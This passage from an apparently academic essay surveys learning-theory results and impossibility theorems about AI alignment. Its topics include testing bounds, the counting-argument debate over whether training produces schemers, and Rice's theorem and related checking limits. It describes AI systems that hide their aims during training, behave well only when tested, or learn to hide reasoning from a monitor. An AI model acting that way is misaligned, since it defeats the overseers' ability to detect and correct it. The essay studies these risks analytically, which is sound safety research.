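The strongest results concern testing a finished system. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and an evaluator picks 600 requirements at random from T, tests the system on 35 fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. By one theorem, a system that violates more than 1% of all requirements by a margin of more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing, however large or complicated it is. The evaluator must settle on the system before the test, though, and a developer who uses the result to improve it needs a new set of requirements for the next test. Estimating the gap between success on the training requirements and success on all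 requirements takes more data. The simplest method given needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. By another theorem, the number of requirements needed to estimate it to within ε must in general grow with 1/ε², whatever the method.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a more limited result about training. Their procedure repeatedly trains a model, giving more weight each time to the requirements that it still fails, and then combines the models by choosing one at random for each use. With high probability, this combination meets every training requirement. But the theorem assumes that some single model meets almost all the requirements by a margin, and that training always gets close to the best possible weighted average. Someone who expects a hard world may doubt either assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover requirements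 outside the training set.

They leave the proxy complexity of learning open. In the simplest case, the earlier formula applies with requirements in place of examples, if the developer can measure the average loss on each requirement exactly. A class of 2²⁰ systems then needs about 1,690 requirements, which a large team could write. The network with a billion weights would need 1.1 trillion. Real networks may need far fewer, as they do with examples, but nobody has proved this.

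T is the weakest part of the framework for judging dangerous systems. An evaluator can only check testable requirements, so if a system behaves well exactly when tested, every draw from T will show good behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to T, and that constructing a faithful T remains an open problem.

### Counting schemers

Many pessimistic arguments appeal to the sheer number of bad goals that would fit the training data. The best known is about *scheming*, in which a system hides its aims during training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report called *Scheming AIs*, set out the argument roughly like this:

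1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, because looking aligned now helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them.

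Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody in which training should produce a network that has only memorised its training data. Such a network can do anything on other inputs, so there are more of them than networks that do well on new data, which have to compute a fairly specific function. They apply this argument to an experiment in which networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of these that also gets most other sums right was too small for their software to calculate. Yet the trained networks do generalise to new sums. The PAC formula wouldn't have predicted this either. Even with a 50% error rate allowed, 992 examples are enough only for a class of about 2⁷¹¹ functions, and a network with 45 16-bit weights has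 more settings than that.

Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data, and got some that had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on a test. Many were close to the network that ordinary training finds, which scored 98.5%. So ordinary training avoids networks that only memorise their training data, even when many are nearby.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every outcome should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and choose a chord of the circle at random, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two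 endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The post also gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would give an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution readily produces legs.

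The parody seems to refute the step from "more" to "probably". But Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that the credence in spontaneous scheming should be perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify so low a number. That would take evidence that training is biased against schemers, and they mention some. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. That argument is much weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

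Carlsmith replied that the hazy argument survives. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems right to give Chinese food a high probability. We then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer about golf, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese restaurants. To argue from the absence of overfitting to the absence of scheming, someone would have to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Consistent behaviour during and after training doesn't qualify, because a schemer is consistent in the sense that it pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity might qualify, but a schemer's goal could be simpler than an aligned system's. Carlsmith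 also thinks that the extra thinking a schemer has to do counts against scheming, and accepts that good evidence about inductive bias would quickly outweigh any count.

Hubinger's version of the argument, in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, counts programs instead of functions. If every program is a string of 100 bits, a rule that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ strings implement it, while only 2⁵⁰ strings implement a rule that takes 50 bits. The shorter rule is about a billion times as common. Relatively few strings implement memorisation, because a table of 992 answers takes up many bits, so the parody no longer works. But as another participant objected, the argument now depends entirely on simplicity and not on counting. Whether schemers are more common than aligned systems depends on how many bits each takes to specify in whatever "language" training amounts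 to, and nobody has measured that.

The same participant cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although a vast number of unintended rules would still have fitted the training data. This is encouraging evidence that an intended goal can take little data to specify. But the system was not aware that it was in training, so it couldn't have pretended to have the intended goal.

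Both sides of the dispute are guessing at the fraction of random seeds that lead to a schemer, given a recipe and data set. Once we have a precise definition of a schemer, mathematics fixes that fraction, just as it fixes the result of each run. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference as a claim about what a process will produce, since dice land evenly only because people design them to. Carlsmith uses something like it to decide how confident to be while the fraction is unknown. These positions are compatible. If the fraction is close to zero, someone who began with a 30% credence in scheming was wrong about the mathematics but not necessarily unreasonable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the likelihood that training leads to undesirable long-term goals anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and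 where people deploy it.

### Theorems and regularities

Most of what people know about the inductive bias of large networks comes from experiments. For instance, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and a little further training can undo a model's safety training. These results describe patterns in the data people actually have. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a training recipe that beats chance on some tasks must do worse than chance on others, so its success depends on the kinds of tasks the world contains. In a possible world with the same mathematics but differently structured data, the same recipe could fail.

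| Claim | Status | Could it be false in another possible world? |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone don't favour any output on an unseen input | Theorem | No |
| About 1,690 examples are enough for a class of 2²⁰ rules | Theorem, for independent examples from one distribution | No, but its conditions could fail |
| A particular run learns to add from 992 particular sums | Result of a calculation, which people learned by running it | No |
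| Wider networks usually generalise better | Regularity | Yes, with different data |
| The usual recipes rarely produce schemers | Conjecture | Yes, with different data |

The addition experiment is unusual because its data are mathematical too, unlike photographs or human ratings. The data for a chess program that learns only by playing against itself are also mathematical.

A regularity can make an easy world likely, but it can't rule out hard worlds. A theorem would have to assume that the data have a certain structure, then prove that the training recipe finds a solution that generalises in a certain way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment needs results of this kind. In their account, patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and these structures determine what it does in new situations. Small systems provide direct evidence for the first link.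 Simple networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and small language models learn pairs of neighbouring words before they can match nested brackets.

Their most worrying example comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose that the data single out the aligned solution as the most accurate, but that there is also a simpler, misaligned solution that is almost as accurate. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates on n examples. Leaving out smaller terms, this learner prefers the simpler solution as long as

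n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in average loss).

If the complexities differ by 50 units and the losses by 0.001, the right-hand side is 50,000, and the learner prefers the misaligned solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples. So even perfectly chosen data may lead to the misaligned solution if there is too little of it.

Watanabe's result is a theorem about Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by making many small adjustments to the weights, and it is a hypothesis that the two behave alike. Carroll and colleagues found some support for it in small networks, which moved towards a simpler solution first and settled on a more complex one later. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the data. A bias towards simplicity can evidently help or hurt, and its effect on alignment depends on whether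 the aligned solution is the simpler one.

One of the two objections to their programme that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider is that trial and error will be enough, since it has brought machine learning this far with almost no theory. They reply that tinkerers built the early steam engines, but as engineers raised the pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one, which may not be possible after a much more powerful AI system fails.

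Critics also object that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. The researchers reply that simple tools have already revealed much interpretable structure in language models, and that larger models may even be easier to understand. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who studied the inside of stars even though he wrote in 1926 that it seemed less accessible than any other region of the universe.

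## What impossibility theorems about alignment exclude

Learning theory does not settle whether developers can rely on training to produce aligned systems. Some researchers have tried to answer the question with theorems about what any program can do, however it was made, and a few present the results as proof that alignment is impossible. If they were right, every easy world would be mathematically impossible, and level 10 of Martin's scale would be correct.

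These theorems rule out some worlds, but most concern checking whether a system is aligned, and alignment isn't necessarily hard in a world where nobody can check every system.

### No program can check every program

The oldest of these results is Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a program D existed, a programmer could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then loops forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will loop forever. D's prediction about G would be wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

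Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how the code is written. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to alignment. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program is aligned, and suppose we count a program that never answers as not aligned. Take an aligned program A and any program M with an input w. Build a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs A on its own input. If M stops on w, the new program behaves like A, so it is aligned. If M never stops, the new program never answers, so it is not aligned. The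 checker could therefore be used to tell whether M stops on w, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and w. If we instead count a program that never answers as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned program in place of A.

Rice's theorem therefore rules out one kind of easy world, in which developers train systems by any method they like, run each one through a checker that is never wrong, and release only those that pass. Such a checker is impossible, however much computing power it has.

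But the theorem only applies to a checker that covers all programs, always answers and is always right. If we drop any of these demands, a useful checker may be possible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a gatekeeper can still check when deciding whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written. If the rule forbids some action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it performs the action, but no method can confirm every case of compliance, because a program that has behaved well so far may misbehave at the next step.

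One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test, but proving it safe would also prove the conjecture.

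Another example shows that a system nobody can certify may still be safe. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, we can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety from that checker and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the checker certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action, making the certificate false. Since the checker never certifies unsafe programs, it never certifies this one, and so the search never ends and the program stays safe.

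Programs like these are rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching the first 32 missed only 0.2%. Watching the first 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is only partly reassuring, because random programs have no aims, and pessimists worry most about systems that would try to get past a checker.

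### Systems that always stop

Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only systems that always stop. A standard neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If inputs are L bits long, someone could run the network on all 2^L of them and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. If no output fails, the network is aligned by the judge's standard.

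Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this would take far too long. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. They suggest instead running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. The combined system then always passes the judge's check, but it may not be much use if it often gives the dummy answer.

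Everything now depends on the judge recognising every unacceptable output, which may be most of the original problem. If the network writes programs, for instance, the judge has to decide whether they are safe to run, and Rice's theorem applies to those programs even though the network itself always stops.

Loops cause similar trouble. An AI agent calls a model repeatedly until the model produces a final output, which may never happen. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that such a loop can undo the guarantee and that limiting the number of steps restores it. It also stresses that a system that always stops can be checked for alignment but can still be misaligned.

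Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite systems doesn't solve the problem, and appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Sentences of first-order logic describe objects and the relations between them using "for all" and "there is". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer's memory and everything that happens in it during a run.

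The proof again uses programs that may not stop. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from a correct start, through steps that each follow from the one before, to a halt. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M stops. So if M never stops, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops. We can already identify programs that stop by running them, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

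This rules out worlds where a single method can determine, for *any* safety requirement, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware. It doesn't rule out a proof that one particular requirement always holds. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether any one finite system is safe. Melo and colleagues claimed no more than this, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't refute them.

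Gumbau Mezquita answers that an advanced AI will modify itself, so a certificate for the current version won't cover later ones. But if the system stays on one computer with m bits of memory, all its future versions are among that computer's 2^m possible states, and the search would include them. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for a system that can add hardware or copy itself elsewhere.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. This doesn't follow from the theorem behind it, which covers safe and unsafe systems together. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input. The modified program answers no input except possibly 0, so a checker that always predicts "no longer safe" would be right about every program that was safe before.

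The objection about computing time is much better. Chess is finite, but it has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to go through. Pérez-Acle proves a general limit of this kind. If a checker always correctly predicts whether a program will perform the forbidden action within T steps, it must itself run for about T steps on some short programs. For those programs, it can't be much faster than running the program in isolation and watching. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong if it finishes early enough to leave the program time to do this.

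So a world with a fast, infallible checker for all programs is impossible, even if every program has a time limit. Engineers get around this by rejecting some safe programs. For example, the eBPF verifier lets a small program run inside an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the program safe. Developers can write their programs in a form that it can prove safe. Nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable AI system that would pass a comparable check.

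### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. According to Yao, people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules they want a system to follow, but making the system safe would take examples that only someone with the full list could provide. This argument assumes that a learner needs examples covering a whole rule. Some networks learn to add from 992 sums, without such coverage. Whether networks can learn safety the same way depends on their inductive bias.

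Yao supports the argument with five mathematical "pillars", the best of which concerns how hard it is to check that a system is safe. Suppose a system takes one yes-or-no input for each variable in a logical formula, and acts safely exactly when the inputs make the formula true. The system is then perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and determining whether a given formula is always true is a *coNP-complete* problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all such problems.

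The proof works only if the evaluator tolerates no bad inputs. One bad input out of 2^m gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, and the theorem requires a tolerance below that. Yao says that society will demand a tolerance of about one in a billion from powerful systems, and that this is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the theorem covers a tolerance of one in a billion only when m is 29 or less. There are then at most 537 million possible inputs, and an evaluator could try them all. For larger systems, about 3 billion random tests would be enough, because a system that fails on more than one input in a billion has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, however large m is.

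Yao's defence is that random tests are the wrong standard for a capable system with bad aims, because such a system would look for the rare situations where safeguards fail. This is a good point, but it is a claim about behaviour that the theorem doesn't establish.

Other pillars are meant to show that safe systems are vanishingly rare. In one theorem, Yao considers every function that gives a yes-or-no answer to each of 2^m inputs and assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe, so the safe fraction is 1 in 2^(2^m). With m = 10, that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The result comes almost entirely from the assumption. If instead only three of the 1,024 inputs have one unsafe answer each, and either answer is safe for the rest, one function in eight is safe.

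Another theorem is supposed to show that safe settings of a network's weights have *measure zero*, meaning that a random setting has probability zero of being safe. The proof defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. This is false for any network whose margin is above ε, because continuity keeps the margin above ε for all sufficiently similar weights. If any such network exists, the set of safe settings therefore has positive volume.

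Yao's own simulation also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. If safe policies were a set of measure zero, the sample would have contained none.

Two more results depend on this one or assume its conclusion. Yao assumes as an axiom that safe systems form a very thin set, and uses this to show that training will almost never reach one. The argument that no finite amount of data can teach safety starts from a prior probability of zero for safe systems. Anyone who gives them a positive probability can accept both theorems and remain optimistic. *The Alignment Trap* still establishes only a limit on checking. If coNP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no possible world has a fast method that can tell, for every system, whether it has even one bad input.

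### The cost of agreement

Checking a finished system is only one part of alignment. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what they are trying to achieve. The framework has four main quantities:

- M, the number of tasks;
- N, the number of agents, including at least one person and one AI system;
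- ε, the largest disagreement that they will accept;
- δ, the acceptable probability of failure.

Each task has at most D possible states, and a function gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state. They exchange messages, such as their current estimates of the value, until any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε on every task. Nayebi proves that rational agents can achieve this with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and that the number of messages they need is at most some constant times

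MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The proof has two stages. As long as the agents disagree, it takes at most about N messages for at least one of them to learn to distinguish states that it couldn't tell apart before. This can happen only about ND times per task. After that, the agents' beliefs are consistent with all of them having started from the same probabilities, and an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson limits how long such agents can keep disagreeing. This second stage doesn't depend on D.

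D can be enormous. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is 2³⁰, or about a billion, and each extra feature doubles it. For one task and two agents, Nayebi simplifies the limit to a constant times (D + 1/(ε²δ²)). With 30 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 1.07 billion and the second is 4 million. Nayebi concludes that alignment is possible in principle but often impractical. When the agents have limited computing power and their messages contain errors, Nayebi's guarantee still holds, but the resources required also grow exponentially with the number of tasks and agents.

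However, these are upper bounds, so they leave open the possibility that agreement is much faster. Ruling out worlds in which agreement takes little communication requires a lower bound. Nayebi proves that for some tasks, any method of communication needs at least a constant times MN² log(1/ε) bits, which doesn't depend on D. In the example above, the lower bound for the two agents is only 6 bits, while the upper bound is about a billion messages. The lower bound becomes exponential only if the number of tasks or agents is exponential.

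The tasks in the proof are also artificial. Each agent holds a random whole number that the others don't know, and all of them must estimate the total. The numbers in one task give no information about the numbers in the next, so a thousand tasks take a thousand times as much communication as one. Knowing some of a person's preferences, however, probably does help predict others. Someone who learns that a friend hates being lied to about money can make a good guess at how the friend would feel about being lied to by a doctor.

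The N² in the lower bound looks like a mistake. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, which comes to about 3 million bits for 1,000 agents and the same ε and δ. But one message can serve many pairs. If everyone sends a rounded number to a single agent, who adds them up and sends back the total, about 42,000 bits are enough.

The part that depends on M is more convincing. It rules out worlds where people and AI systems reach agreement on a vast number of unrelated questions with little communication, but not worlds where people's wishes have enough structure for a system to learn most of them from a few. Nayebi assumes that the agents are honest and want to agree, so the guarantee of eventual agreement doesn't cover a system that misreports its estimates.

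### From "no guarantee" to "no solution"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes perhaps the strongest recent case that alignment is unsolvable. Großmann argues that even with a precise target, nobody can in general build or certify a system that is sure to meet it in all the open-ended conditions of real use. Part of the evidence is mathematical. Verification is undecidable for sufficiently expressive programs, and verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so verification can be hard even for programs that always halt. Other evidence is experimental, such as the finding that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide what it is doing.

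Großmann concedes that the theorems are "general worst-case results", which don't imply that every system or property is hard to verify, and accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The reply is that anyone who asks for a general guarantee is asking about the worst case. This is fair, but then "not solvable" means only that no general guarantee is available, which is a much weaker claim than it sounds. Every system people build could still turn out well without such a guarantee. The experiments can't establish a stronger claim, because they show what current training methods tend to do, and that can't rule out any world.

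The word "unsolvable" can stand for three quite different claims:

| Claim | Logical form | Worlds it would make impossible | Do the theorems prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method verifies every system | For every method, there is a system on which it fails | Easy worlds that rely on a universal checker | Yes |
| No safe and useful system exists | Every system is either unsafe or useless | All easy worlds that depend on building such a system | No |
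| This system is unsafe | One named system is unsafe | Worlds where the same system is safe with the same inputs and the same human wishes | No |

The first claim doesn't imply the second. A method can fail on one system and work on a million others. A system that no method certifies may still be safe, like the program that searches for its own certificate.

The first claim also does not imply the third. For any single system, some program trivially gives the right verdict, because one program always prints "safe", another always prints "unsafe", and one of them is right. Knowing which one is right can be hard even when the system is a short program, as Goldbach's conjecture shows. But only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. As Gumbau Mezquita concludes, whether a particular deployed system ever fails is an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle in advance.

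The first claim should therefore change most people's credences only slightly. Suppose someone has a 60% credence in easy worlds, and 5 of those percentage points depend on a universal checker. On learning of Rice's theorem, they should drop those 5 points. If they scale up the rest in proportion, their credence in easy worlds becomes 55/95, or about 58%. The theorem would matter far more to someone whose optimism depended entirely on such a checker. Neither person has learned anything about worlds that are hard because developers spend too little.

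### Theorems that include usefulness

No theorem can rule out every safe AI system, because a program that halts at once never does anything harmful. Melo and colleagues give this as an example of a trivially safe program. Requiring the program to answer doesn't exclude all trivial cases. Pérez-Acle describes two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which always answer, never leak a secret and never perform the forbidden action. A checker can recognise every program of this form from its code.

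To show that alignment is impossible, a theorem would need to define a useful task and prove that any system capable of it must be unsafe. The task would have to be demanding, since a pocket calculator is both useful and safe. The pessimist's claim is about systems that can do something like the work of a whole research institute, and nobody has proved that such systems must be unsafe. Even stating the theorem would be hard, because it would require mathematically precise definitions of both the work and the harm.

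At least one theorem of this type covers a narrower kind of usefulness. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. The defender and the attacker have limited computing power or information, and the AI is less constrained. Mattsson and colleagues prove a fundamental trade-off between being helpful and being harmless as long as the advice remains public. In Großmann's summary, if the AI can't tell a benign user from a malicious one, any advice that fully helps the benign user also helps the malicious one.

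This rules out worlds in which an AI gives everyone full help with tasks like the one in the game without ever helping an attacker. It still allows an AI that gives less help, or one that can tell who is asking. The result would also hold for an AI with perfect intentions, because the trade-off arises when the AI can't tell which users are attackers.

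## How impossible worlds represent what a reasoner has not ruled out

The existing theorems exclude few easy worlds and few hard ones, so most people who think about alignment still take both seriously. If an easy world and a hard world share every contingent fact, at least one of them contradicts mathematics, but perhaps nobody knows which. Logicians represent this uncertainty by adding *impossible worlds* to the possible ones. An impossible world is a description of how things are that contradicts a truth of logic or mathematics.

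### Where logical omniscience comes from

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard model of belief in 1962. It starts with a set of possible worlds. A world is *open* to an agent if nothing the agent believes rules it out, and learning something closes some of the open worlds. The agent believes a sentence φ if and only if φ is true in every open world. For example, someone who believes that it is raining in Canberra has no open world where Canberra is dry.

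This rule gives every agent unlimited powers of reasoning. Suppose that an agent believes φ, and that φ logically implies ψ.

1. Since the agent believes φ, φ is true in every open world.
2. All the open worlds are possible, and ψ is true in every possible world where φ is true.
3. So ψ is true in every open world.
4. So the agent believes ψ.

An agent that believes φ also believes ψ, however long the proof from φ to ψ is. The agent also believes every logical truth, even if it has no other beliefs, because logical truths hold in every possible world.

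In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, the philosopher Zeynep Soysal (2023) gives the example of Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. Ola can order the right amount of school gear, but she has no idea whether the number of students is prime. Because 6,299 is prime, every possible world with 6,299 students has a prime number of them, so the standard model implies that Ola already believes the number is prime. The model likewise implies that anyone who knows the recipe, data and seed of a training run already believes the truth about the resulting system.

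In 1975 Hintikka suggested adding worlds that "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives", even though logic excludes them. Veikko Rantala later worked out how sentences get their truth values in these worlds. In a possible world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts, so "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. An impossible world is a list of the sentences that are true in it, so using one doesn't require believing that impossible places exist. The list can include "A and B" but leave out A.

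The rule for belief stays the same, except that the open worlds can now be possible or impossible. The derivation then fails at step 2, because an open impossible world can contain φ without ψ. For example, Ola can leave open a world where the school has 6,299 students and the number of students is not prime. Ordinary logic does not change, because the agent's actual world is still a possible one and logicians judge validity only by the possible worlds.

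### One easy world and one hard world

A small invented model shows how this works. It uses three sentences:

- C: the developers use a certain recipe, data set and seed.
- S: training produces a system that follows a certain simple rule.
- A: the system is aligned.

A reasoner believes C and, taking people's wishes as fixed, has proved C → S ("if C, then S") and S → A, but has not combined the two results. This leaves two worlds that the reasoner has not ruled out. Both contain C, C → S and S → A. The easy world also contains S and A, while the hard world contains ¬A ("not A").

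The person believes whatever is true in both worlds, so they believe C and the two results, but neither A nor ¬A. The hard world is impossible, because its first three sentences imply A. This isn't obvious from its list of sentences, because no sentence is listed along with its negation. The person then makes two inferences by *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Y" from "X" and "if X, then Y".

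| | Easy world | Hard world | Does the person believe A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | C, C → S, S → A, S, A | C, C → S, S → A, ¬A | No |
| **After inferring S** | No change | C, C → S, S → A, ¬A, S | No |
| **After inferring A** | No change | Closed, because it would contain both A and ¬A | Yes |

This way of closing worlds comes from Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*. When an agent makes an inference, Solaki adds the conclusion to each open world that contains the premises, and closes any world where the conclusion contradicts a sentence already in it.

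The person has learned something without making a new observation. If the second result had been S → ¬A, the same two inferences would have ruled out the easy world instead. Until someone completes the proof, the two worlds have the same status in the model. For a real training run, the proof might be the whole calculation, so both worlds would stay open to anyone who had neither done it nor heard the result. Impossible worlds also help with questions such as "What would happen if this recipe failed?", because if failure is impossible, any answer is trivially true on the standard account.

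Solaki's agents also have limited resources, such as time and memory, and each rule of inference uses some of them up. In one example, Alice sees two cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, and knows that any card with an even number is red on the back. The first card shows an 8, so by modus ponens its other side is red. The second shows brown, so its number can't be even, but to infer this Alice needs *modus tollens*, the rule that leads from "if X, then Y" and "not Y" to "not X". Experiments suggest people find this rule harder than modus ponens. If Alice is short of time, she may not rule out an impossible world where the brown card has an even number.

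### Too little logic or too much

The model above had one impossible world, chosen by hand. A general theory has to specify which impossible worlds can be open to an agent, and the most permissive answer is that any list of sentences counts as one. Describing some people's beliefs may require this much freedom. The philosopher Daniel Nolan imagines someone who thinks that their god is beyond logic and therefore believes that it both exists and doesn't exist.

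But a model with no restrictions can't explain ordinary good sense. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* gives the example of someone about to leave the house who sees heavy snow, believes that they should wear a winter jacket if it is snowing heavily, and puts one on. To explain this, we have to assume that they drew the obvious conclusion, but the unrestricted model allows an agent who never draws any conclusions. Such an agent could believe every line of a short proof that the hard world is impossible and still not rule that world out.

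Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, for instance one in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The agent then knows everything that follows in the weaker logic, however long the proof. Bjerring and Skipper point out that this also misdescribes a program that searches for proofs in classical logic. Such a program uses all of classical logic and misses some consequences only because its time and memory are limited.

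Omniscience returns under the natural compromise of letting impossible worlds break the laws of logic only in ways that are hard to notice, so that every world respects every *easy* inference. Suppose that ψ follows from φ by a long proof with intermediate lines q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, where each line follows easily from the ones before. A world that contains φ and respects easy inferences must contain q₁, then q₂, then q₃, and eventually ψ. Bjerring and Skipper note that the same argument applies directly to beliefs, without any worlds. Anyone who believes every easy consequence of everything they believe must also believe all the other consequences, including the hardest.

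The problem is especially clear for a training run, which consists of additions and multiplications that are each easy to check. If a world has the right answer to every one of them, it also has the right final system. A world where the same run produces a different system must therefore get some simple calculation wrong or leave out a step.

### Bjerring's theorem

The philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves a sharper version of this result. A world is *blatantly* impossible if at most one application of a standard rule is enough to derive an explicit contradiction, A and ¬A, from its sentences. An inconsistent world is *subtly* impossible if this takes more steps. The theorem is that no collection of worlds can meet all three of these conditions:

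- It contains at least one impossible world.
- Every world in it is complete, meaning that for every sentence A, the world contains either A or ¬A.
- None of its worlds is blatantly impossible.

Without the first condition, every agent is logically omniscient. Without the third, an agent may fail to notice even the most obvious contradictions.

The proof relies on a standard fact about propositional logic, the logic of words like "not", "and" and "if". A set of sentences is consistent if it meets two requirements for all sentences A and B:

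1. It contains exactly one of A and ¬A.
2. It contains A → B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

To see why, we can call each basic sentence true if it is in the set and false if it isn't. The two requirements then guarantee that every longer sentence in the set is also true. So an impossible complete world must violate at least one of the requirements.

If it violates the first, it contains both A and ¬A, since a complete world can't lack both. If it violates the second, there are two cases. It may contain A → B and A but lack B. It then contains ¬B, because it is complete, and modus ponens gives B in one step. Or it may lack A → B even though it lacks A or contains B. It then contains ¬(A → B) and either ¬A or B. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so ¬(A → B) gives both A and ¬B in one step, and one of these contradicts what the world already contains. Every complete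 impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible.

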